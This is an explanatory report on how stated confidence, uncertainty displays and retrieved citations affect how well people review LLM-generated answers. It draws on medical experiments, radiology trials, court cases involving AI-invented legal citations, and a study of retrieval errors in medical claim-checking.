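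The other 179 participants saw answers in nine versions, which combined three levels of stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34. Participants trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, but they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. A long explanation for a wrong answer apparently makes it more believable without helping a lay reader test it.

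Stated confidence also had a strong effect, with readers giving higher estimates to answers that sounded surer. The researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's internal confidence, so they then selected the cases where the two happened to match, with "not sure" on low-confidence answers and "sure" on high-confidence ones. In those cases, readers estimated the models' accuracy more closely and told right answers from wrong ones better than in the first experiment.

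No participant used a system whose hedges tracked its confidence. The hedges were matched to confidence only afterwards, in the analysis, although UC Irvine's press release (2025) describes the wording as linked to the model's confidence from the start. The result could therefore be too pessimistic. These participants saw hedges on good and bad answers alike, whereas someone who reads 40 answers with well-placed hedges may learn to rely on them.

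Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after reading the model's, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Steyvers and colleagues attribute this to a lack of independent knowledge. The participants could tell which answers were doubtful but did not know better ones. A lawyer with a case database can check doubtful answers, so the result is weak evidence of what she would do with the same hedges.

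### How readers take a hedge

People who can consult other sources seem to benefit from hedges. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered hard yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI, and three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links to sources. The engine stated its answers plainly to one group, hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") to another, and hedged impersonally ("It's not clear, but…") to the third.

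Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges made people less confident in the engine and less inclined to agree with it, and more of their final answers were correct. An exploratory analysis suggests that they accepted fewer of the engine's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. That doesn't establish that the two kinds of hedge differ, since one effect can reach significance while a similar one just misses it. They may differ, though, because readers could take "It's not clear" to mean that medical science has no firm answer, which would give them less reason to suspect the engine.

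Kim and colleagues varied the hedges at random across right and wrong answers, because they did not want to assume that a model's hedges are accurate. People therefore could not use the hedges to tell which answers were wrong, but they still did better, presumably because the hedges made them more careful in general. That helps a reader who has time to look everything up, but it would not help a partner choose which 15 of 60 citations to check. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of design guidance that draws on this experiment, recommends first-person hedges but warns that such measures can backfire, and tells designers to test them on a system's actual users.

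A hedge can backfire if readers take it more strongly than the model's confidence warrants. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's | 8% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
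| I am sure it's | 84% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

Every percentage is a multiple of four, so there were probably about 25 judgments for each phrase. With so few, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the first two phrases and the rest is far too large for that. Yet "I'm not 100% sure" is true even of a claim that is 99% likely to be right. The word "maybe" must have contributed, but "not 100% sure" was also among the hedges that chat models of the time used most.

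The harm done by an exaggerated hedge depends on what the reader does next. A lawyer who looks up every case that the model is "not 100% sure" about loses a few minutes. But if she deletes those cases without checking them, she may throw out good authorities and weaken her argument, replacing over-reliance on the model with under-reliance.

### Putting a number into words

A developer who has a good confidence score might ask a language model to put it into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on a similar task. Each model received 100 estimates of the same risk, as if from 100 runs of a forecasting program. It then had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely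 certain". The forecasts concerned floods, cancer, severe drug reactions, bets, restaurants and the northern lights.

The distinction is like the one between a treatment's chance of working and the strength of the evidence for that figure. If 100 runs of a program all put a patient's risk at around 30%, the physician can plan on 30%. If the estimates range from 5% to 60%, she should probably order another test, even though the average may be the same.

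The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on whether its stronger phrases went with larger numbers, and took points off for phrases the model never used. They call this calibration, but it is closer to discrimination because it concerns order. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, and its phrases were on average only about 8 percentage points from the values experts attach to them. On firmness it scored 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. The models mostly wrote "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", regardless of the spread of the estimates.

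Giving the models the summary figures directly did not help, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words rather than doing the arithmetic. But the test was also rather demanding. For risks near 50%, the standard deviation of the estimates ran from about 7 percentage points in the widest forecasts to under 2 in the narrowest. A careful statistician would hardly call any of these "completely uncertain", yet a model loses points for avoiding the phrase. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored firmness by the variance of the forecasts, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

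Showing the reviewer the number itself avoids this loss, but Kim and colleagues cite research in which even experts misread numerical uncertainty. They used words in their experiment partly because people find them more intuitive. For expert review, a developer could show both the number and a phrase, with the phrase for each range of numbers fixed in advance rather than left to the model each time.

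### Finding the doubtful part of an answer

A reviewer also needs to know which part of a document the doubt is about. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compares three ways of showing doubt at different levels of detail. Its 192 participants, recruited in the United States through Prolific, had experience with language models, and nearly all had at least a bachelor's degree, but none worked in medicine.

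Each participant answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which got four right and four wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw one score for the whole answer, obtained by prompting the model. The third group saw a diagram of the main claim with the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw the answer with red shading on individual words, darker where the token probability was lower.

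| Uncertainty shown | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Final answers correct | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score per answer | 77% | 55% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Scores for reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays reliably changed accuracy. Shading words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, and people agreed more often whether it was right or wrong. One possible explanation is that when only a few words are red, people assume the rest has already been checked. The effect was barely statistically significant, and the researchers tested many outcomes, so it needs to be replicated.

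Shading words also has a more basic problem, because token probabilities depend on the wording as well as the claim. In the invented legal answer, "runs from" could be shaded because "starts on" would have worked just as well, while the wrong starting date stayed unmarked. Some participants said the shading guided their attention, but others called it "visual noise". Reviewers need uncertainty marked for each claim, rather than for each word or the whole answer.

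The scores for reasoning steps come closest to that, and they had a different effect. People who saw these scores opened links about 32 times per 100 questions, compared with 56 times in the group without scores, and searched the web 25 times instead of 34. They checked less even though they were also less confident in their final answers, which looks like the worst combination for review. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a form of checking.

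The search data can also be read more favorably, however. People who saw scores for reasoning steps searched on 34% of the questions that the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. People who saw no scores searched on 34% of questions overall, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers. Nearly all of the drop in searches therefore seems to have been on right answers, where a search was least needed, which is what triage should achieve. But people who saw the step scores still accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw no scores.

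Searching evidently didn't settle these questions for people without medical training. One participant reported careful checking and high confidence but got only half the answers right. A physician would learn more from the same search, and anyone can check whether a legal citation exists. But some checks require judgment, such as deciding whether a case supports an argument. Showing a lawyer where to look will not be enough if she lacks the time or knowledge to judge what she finds.

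The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the level of detail, because the displays also differed in other ways. The shading used token probabilities while the other two used stated confidence, and a bar, a diagram and coloured text look very different. The researchers defend this as realistic because each level needs its own method. They also left the model's scores unadjusted and deliberately did not select answers with accurate scores. A display of poor scores can hardly improve accuracy, so developers can learn more from the result about adding colours to current models than about how people would use a good signal.

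### The second Lahore trial

The most relevant evidence for professionals comes from a second trial by the group behind the first Lahore trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) describes a trial in which 72 physicians trained in using AI worked through six written cases. They could choose to consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 on each case. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

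One group of physicians saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, followed by a numerical rating and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The reviewers who scored the answers did not know which group they came from.

According to the trial registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the traffic light is based on confidence ratings from three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Each model rates its confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT's test accuracy were 88%, for example, ratings of 95%,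 90% and 70% would average 85% and give a red light. If the last rating were 85% instead, the average would be 90% and the light would be orange. Because green requires a 100% rating from all three models, most recommendations would probably get red or orange in practice.

This result supports showing confidence signals to experts, because the physicians were free to ignore the display and still did better with it. The size of the benefit is very uncertain. The interval runs from a gain that a hospital would barely notice to one nearly as large as the estimated harm from wrong advice in the first Lahore trial. The trial recruited 72 participants instead of the 50 planned in its registration, which makes the estimate more precise, provided that the researchers chose the larger number before seeing any results.

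The 7.6 points are also an average over all six cases. If the display made no difference on the three sound recommendations, the gain on the three flawed ones was about 15 points. If orange and red lights also put physicians off some sound advice, the gain on the flawed cases was larger, but losses on the sound cases offset part of it in the average. The registered aim was to improve reasoning on cases with flawed advice, so separate scores for the two kinds of case would best show whether physicians became more discerning or just more suspicious.

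Because the physicians saw the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, the trial can't show which of them helped. To find out, researchers would need two more groups, one with only the figure and one with only the light. A third group could see lights in random colours. If random lights worked nearly as well, then, as with the random hedges in the search engine experiment, the benefit would come from reminding physicians to think rather than telling them which recommendations to doubt.

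The trial also doesn't show what would happen if physicians saw the model's own confidence in its answers. The ratings came from three models reading a finished recommendation. GPT-5.1 was one of them, but the errors it rated had been planted by the researchers and were not its own. Other models may well detect a planted error that clashes with the patient's symptoms or laboratory results, but they are less likely to detect an error they would make themselves, such as the outdated three-year colonoscopy interval. For such natural errors, the light could be orange or even green, and a physician who had learned to trust it would be worse off than one without it.

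*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a trade report, describes another experiment, which varied how a model explained its advice. In it, 101 radiologists in the United States each diagnosed 20 cases with CT or MRI images. Step-by-step reasoning from the model improved their accuracy most. A differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings, made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

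That is surprising, since one might expect a list of alternatives to convey doubt. Perhaps a wrong diagnosis looks better considered when the model lists a few others it rated less likely, whereas a radiologist can check each step of an argument against the image. This would also explain why longer explanations didn't help the readers in the Irvine study, who mostly had no way to test them. The experiment wasn't about confidence signals, but it suggests that reviewers benefit from seeing something they can check as well as the model's confidence.

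### Warnings that cover every answer

Villavicencio and colleagues point out that people often accept wrong answers despite the standing warnings on major chatbots. The same paper cites an experiment by Metzger and colleagues (2024) in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust, so the warnings may still be of some use. But a warning that applies equally to every answer can only make readers more careful in general.

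For the partner with the 60-citation brief, this might mean looking up 20 cases instead of 15. She would then find 4.7 invented cases on average instead of 3.5. If she already knows that models invent cases, the notice may not even change how many cases she looks up. Many participants in the experiment with shaded words, including people who were shown no uncertainty, wrote that they checked answers because they had seen false ones before.

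The accuracy figure in the second Lahore trial is also a blanket warning, but it is more informative than "can make mistakes". A physician who reads that a model is right 88% of the time can expect about 12 errors in 100 recommendations. She still can't tell from this figure which recommendations are wrong, and neither could the German dermatologists from their system's 80%.

Average accuracy, like average calibration, can be misleading for a particular task. ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests is presumably well above 50%, but half of the recommendations in the trial were flawed, so the test figure would have been far too reassuring for those six cases. A hospital that wants to display an accuracy figure should calculate it from its own checked drafts.

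An office can also test the whole display before relying on it. It could plant known errors in some drafts and give all reviewers the same drafts and the same amount of time, but show the confidence signal to only half of them. It should count both the errors each group finds and the true claims each group wrongly deletes, because a display that makes people suspicious of everything would do well on the first count alone. The planted errors should include some that the model states with high confidence, since a reviewer who trusts the display is most likely to miss those.

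## Retrieved sources and what they change for the reviewer

A confidence display can point a reviewer to a doubtful claim, but she still needs a source to check it against. Retrieval grounding, in which the model answers from documents the system fetches for the question, gives her sources to start with. It can also fix errors that no confidence signal reveals. For example, a model that learned the outdated three-year colonoscopy interval can still answer correctly if its input includes the current guideline.

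### From search to citation

Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, tested a fairly typical system, which checks health claims against PubMed, a database of biomedical articles. It works in three steps:

1. The software rewrites the claim as a search query and fetches the titles and abstracts of the articles that PubMed returns.
2. A second model scores how closely each article matches the claim, and the software keeps the best few.
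3. The software pastes these abstracts into the prompt, and the language model writes its answer. Nothing forces the answer to agree with the abstracts.

Products for professionals usually add a citation step, in which the model writes a reference next to each claim or the software links the claim to a passage. Each step can fail separately. The search can miss the right document, the selection can drop it, the model can misread it, and the citation can end up next to the wrong sentence.

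None of these steps estimates whether the answer is true. The selection score, which looks a little like a confidence score, measures how well a document matches the question. A superseded guideline about the right kind of polyp would therefore score very well.

Like hedges, citations help a reviewer choose which claims to check first only if they vary with the truth of the claims, for example if the model is wrong more often about the claims it leaves uncited. If it puts a citation after every sentence, true or false, the citations don't help her choose.

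### Checking the source instead of the claim

With a citation, a reviewer can check whether the source supports the claim instead of having to find out whether the claim is true, which may mean researching the subject from scratch. A physician can compare a sentence with a page of a guideline in a minute or two, even if she doesn't know the studies behind the guideline. A lawyer checking 60 citations can finish in three hours if each one opens at the right paragraph and takes three minutes to read. Reading the decisions in full might take her 20 hours.

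A claim can match its source and still be false. Suppose a draft makes 100 cited claims, 9 of them false. Ten of the claims have no support in their sources, and 6 of those are false. The other 3 false claims match their sources, but the sources are wrong. A reviewer who opens every source and deletes the unsupported claims removes 6 false claims and 4 true ones. The error rate falls from 9% to about 3.3% (3 in 90). She can't find the last 3 errors by repeating the same check, and she has now approved them.

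A reviewer who reads only the linked paragraph can still be misled. In a court ruling, the paragraph may come from a dissent or summarise the losing side's argument. In a medical article, it may describe an older belief that the study refuted.

Reviewers may also disagree about whether a text supports a claim. Deka and Singh asked two master's students in biotechnology to judge 100 answers from systems with and without retrieval. The students agreed exactly on only 56 answers when judging whether the evidence in them had support. Cohen's kappa was 0.39, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experienced lawyers judging case law might agree more often, but checking whether a text supports a claim takes more judgment than looking up whether a case exists.

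### The errors that remain

In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing litigants before it for two years. According to Legal Cheek's *European Court of Human Rights bans lawyer over fake cases* (2026), she had used AI to draft submissions that cited invented cases, invented paragraphs in real judgments, and real cases that were irrelevant or contradicted her argument. A source can also be real and accurately reported but outdated or wrong. Retrieval affects each of these errors differently.

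| Error | What the reviewer finds when she looks up the source | Effect of retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | Nothing | Removes most of these errors if the software allows only documents it fetched |
| The source doesn't support the claim | A real document, often on the right subject | Can make the error harder to notice |
| The quotation isn't in the source | A real document, perhaps with a similar sentence | Lets software compare the words |
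| The source is outdated or wrong | A document that says what the claim says | Can fix the error or cause it, and makes it look verified |

Retrieval software can remove invented sources because it has a list of the documents it fetched and can reject a citation to anything else. Without that check, the model can still write a case name from its training. A database lookup can also catch invented sources after the draft is finished. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project that compares a brief's citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find.

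The source has to come from somewhere other than the model. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers were challenged over cases that ChatGPT had invented. They responded by submitting copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated, as Charlotin records in *AI Hallucination Cases*. A search engine is not enough of a safeguard if an AI writes its answers. In 2026, a British prosecutor cited a non-existent case in the High Court. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes the Guardian, which understands that the citation came from an AI response during an internet search.

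Unsupported claims are harder to catch, because the search picks documents that share the claim's subject and vocabulary, so a real case can look like a good citation until someone reads it. Suppose an old tool writes 60 citations, of which 6 are invented and 2 are real cases that don't support the argument. A new tool with retrieval also writes 60, with none invented but 4 that don't support the argument. The new tool makes half as many errors. But a partner who checks only whether each case exists would catch the old tool's 6 invented cases and file 2 errors, while with the new tool she would catch nothing and file 4. To benefit from the new tool, she would also have to check whether each case supports the argument.

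A false quotation can still reflect the speaker's views accurately. Willison (2026) reproduces a New York Times correction about a remark the newspaper had wrongly attributed to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. A reader who knew his views might have had no reason to doubt it. If the source is available, software can catch this kind of error fairly easily by searching for the exact words, but it can't check a paraphrase that way.

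An outdated source is the most awkward case because the model's claim matches it. If the search returns the old colonoscopy guideline, the model writes "three years" and cites it, and the physician opens it and reads "three years". She also has to check whether the guideline is still in force. For this kind of check, lawyers use citators, which track whether later courts have overturned or weakened a decision. Commercial citators require a subscription, though Hicks writes that Free Law Project is building a free one.

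### What courts have caught

Damien Charlotin's database gives some idea of how often these errors reach a court. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI, plus some in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. It had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), 2,334 by 23 November.

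One filing can contain several kinds of error. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* counts ten fabricated cases, seven misrepresented ones and one false quotation. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites a separate analysis of 3,609 documented errors by the company LawDistrict, in which 53% were citations to cases that don't exist, 26% misrepresented real cases, and 20% were false quotations. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) also reports fabricated citations as the most common error, in a smaller collection that ends in December 2025.

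These shares cover only the errors that somebody noticed. An invented case is much easier to notice than a misrepresented one, so the true mix may be quite different. If courts catch 80% of invented cases and only 20% of misrepresented ones, then 53 caught inventions imply about 66 in all, and 26 caught misrepresentations imply 130, about twice as many. Nobody knows the real catch rates, but misrepresentation could easily be the more common error.

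The database is also not a random sample of court filings. Charlotin explains that it doesn't cover all fake citations. It depends partly on people sending him cases, and its American coverage is especially good because court records there are easier to get. It had 74 Australian cases in June 2026, according to The Straits Times. Researchers at another centre write in Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move* that their database has 295, but it also covers problems such as misleading witness statements and real but irrelevant law, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

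Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in the database on 12 October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. When people represented themselves, no trained person reviewed the draft, so those cases are weak evidence of how well experts check. The lawyers' cases are more relevant, and they rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

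The quarterly total has recently stopped growing. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". Better tools are a plausible explanation, since retrieval and automatic lookups remove invented cases better than they remove other errors. Lawyers may also have become more careful after reading about the fines.

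These figures probably overstate the decline. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 recorded for the fourth quarter up to then. If both figures are from the same day, at least 33 of the additions were older decisions, so the counts for recent quarters will probably keep rising. A shift towards subtler errors would also lower the count, because courts catch fewer of them. In *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, Keckley (2026) reports that the researcher behind the quarterly figures has warned that the risks of AI in litigation now go beyond hallucinations.

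### Tests of legal research tools

Measuring how often a tool makes errors requires giving it questions and checking all the answers. Varun Magesh and colleagues did this in 2024 with leading commercial research tools that use retrieval. They found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The products have changed since then, so these rates are out of date, but the study showed that a tool can hallucinate even when it searches a real legal database.

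Court records show that such tools still cause trouble. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI product sold with the legal database Westlaw. The appeals court said the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers. Vaquill AI found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. About 57 named ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product made for lawyers. These numbers don't show which kind of tool is safer, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with each.

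In a newer test, the legal AI company Harvey had models write briefs and let them search a real case law database for part of the test. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that later courts had set aside. Harvey has a commercial interest in how people read the results, but these are the errors one would expect to remain once retrieval has dealt with invented cases. A reviewer who opens every source would still miss the dropped arguments.

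### When retrieval leads the model astray

Deka and Singh measured how much retrieval helps models judge medical claims. Each model had to decide whether the evidence supported, contradicted or didn't address each of 1,752 test claims from five collections. The score is macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1 and averages performance over the three verdicts, so a model can't do well by always giving the most common one.

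Models that gave only a verdict scored 0.331 with the claim alone, 0.343 with the retrieved abstracts, and 0.648 with the reference evidence that came with the claims. They could therefore use good evidence, but the search rarely supplied it. The search returned something for 87% of the claims, but where the researchers knew which article a claim came from, that article was among the top ten results only 22% of the time.

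The average hides large differences between the collections.

| Collection | Original article in the top ten | Score without retrieval | Score with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 89.5% | 0.118 | 0.502 |
| SciFact | 0% | 0.291 | 0.486 |
| HealthFC | 0% | 0.335 | 0.471 |
| HealthVer | 6.4% | 0.453 | 0.408 |
| PUBHEALTH | 4.8% | 0.257 | 0.224 |

PubMedQA and SciFact consist largely of claims about biomedical studies, which PubMed covers. The SciFact score rose even though the search never found the original article, presumably because other abstracts had similar evidence. PUBHEALTH includes news and misinformation about public health. A scientific abstract may use the same words as one of these claims without showing whether the claim is true, and the model may then treat the abstract as support. PUBHEALTH claims make up more than half of the test, so they lower the overall result.

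Retrieval made almost no difference on average for models that also had to write out their evidence. With retrieval, their mean score fell from 0.394 to 0.385 and their mean accuracy rose from 40.8% to 42.3%. Deka and Singh conclude that a system should retrieve selectively. When they simulated a system that used retrieval only for the collections where it had helped, the score of the verdict-only models rose from 0.343 to 0.381. They chose those collections using the same test results, so a real system would probably gain less.

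The models in this study were weak at the task. The best one without retrieval or extra training was right 48.3% of the time, and a program that always answered "supported" would have been right 48.6% of the time. A stronger model might ignore an irrelevant abstract more often. The study also used only PubMed and one way of searching it, so searching a hospital's own guidelines might not work as badly. A hospital should test retrieval on the kinds of question its physicians ask.

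### Confidence after retrieval

Retrieved text can also change how sure a model is. Deka and Singh measured this with small classifiers, which give a probability for each of the three verdicts. For each claim, they compared the probability of the right verdict in three conditions, and calculated

recovery = (p with retrieved text − p with claim alone) / (p with reference evidence − p with claim alone)

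Recovery was calculated only for claims where the reference evidence helped, and each value was limited to between −1 and 1. If the right verdict has a probability of 0.40 from the claim alone, 0.90 with the reference evidence and 0.30 with the retrieved abstracts, recovery is (0.30 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = −0.2. The value is negative because the retrieved abstracts made the right verdict less probable.

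Average recovery was negative for all three classifiers, between −0.11 and −0.20. For one of them, BioBERT, the retrieved abstracts turned right verdicts wrong about twice as often as they turned wrong verdicts right (28.2% against 13.5%). Any probability the right verdict loses goes to the wrong ones, so irrelevant text can raise a classifier's confidence in a wrong answer. This is a reason to test a model's calibration again after adding retrieval, though it doesn't establish that a large language model would become overconfident in the same way or that its wording would sound more certain.

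Token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers may be good signals of whether an answer matches the retrieved source, but they don't measure whether the source is correct. If the model's input contains the old guideline, "three" becomes a very likely next token because it appears in the passage. Twenty repeated answers based on that passage will probably all give "three years" too. Both signals then mostly measure how clearly the passage is worded.

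A developer could learn more from agreement between answers by repeating the search as well as the answer. Twenty answers based on one passage would not reveal a conflict with another source. Different queries might find both the old guideline and the new one, and the conflict would then show up as a split between answers of three years and five.

The system still has to show the reader the conflict. Deka and Singh prompted models to rely on retrieved evidence when it was sufficient and to reason conservatively when it was weak or conflicting, but retrieval still gave mixed results. The most useful answer for the physician would give both intervals with the dates of their guidelines, so that she could see at once which one had replaced the other.

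### Whether citations lead to more checking

In principle, citations should lead a reviewer to check more claims, because they make checking cheaper. Suppose an error costs $5,000 and a check costs $10. She should then check any claim with more than a 0.2% chance of being wrong. If a link cuts the cost of a check to $2, that threshold falls to 0.04%.

But a citation may also make the claim look safer. If she thinks a cited claim has only a 0.01% chance of being false, she will skip the check even at $2. By the rule of three, she would need 3 / 0.0004 = 7,500 error-free cases to show that the risk is below the new threshold of 0.04%. References can't replace that evidence, particularly when the tool attaches them to every claim.

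Many people evidently leave sources unopened. In the medical question experiment with shaded words, participants who saw no uncertainty scores opened no links for at least 44% of questions. That experiment didn't compare answers with and without links, so it can't show whether the links made people more or less careful. Researchers could test this by giving three groups of reviewers the same draft with the same planted errors, with working links for one group, plain references for another and no references for the third. Some of the errors should be claims whose cited sources are relevant but don't support them, since a citation would hide those errors best.

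Making citations easy to check doesn't seem to be enough to ensure that people check them. The Romanian lawyer could have looked up hers in HUDOC, the European court's official case law database. The court found that she had not verified some of them at all, and that even a cursory look there would have exposed many of the errors, according to UA.News' *The ECHR has barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants*. An office that wants its staff to open sources can require them to record, next to each citation, the passage that supports the claim. A reviewer can't do that without at least opening the document, and a colleague can check the passage later without repeating the search.
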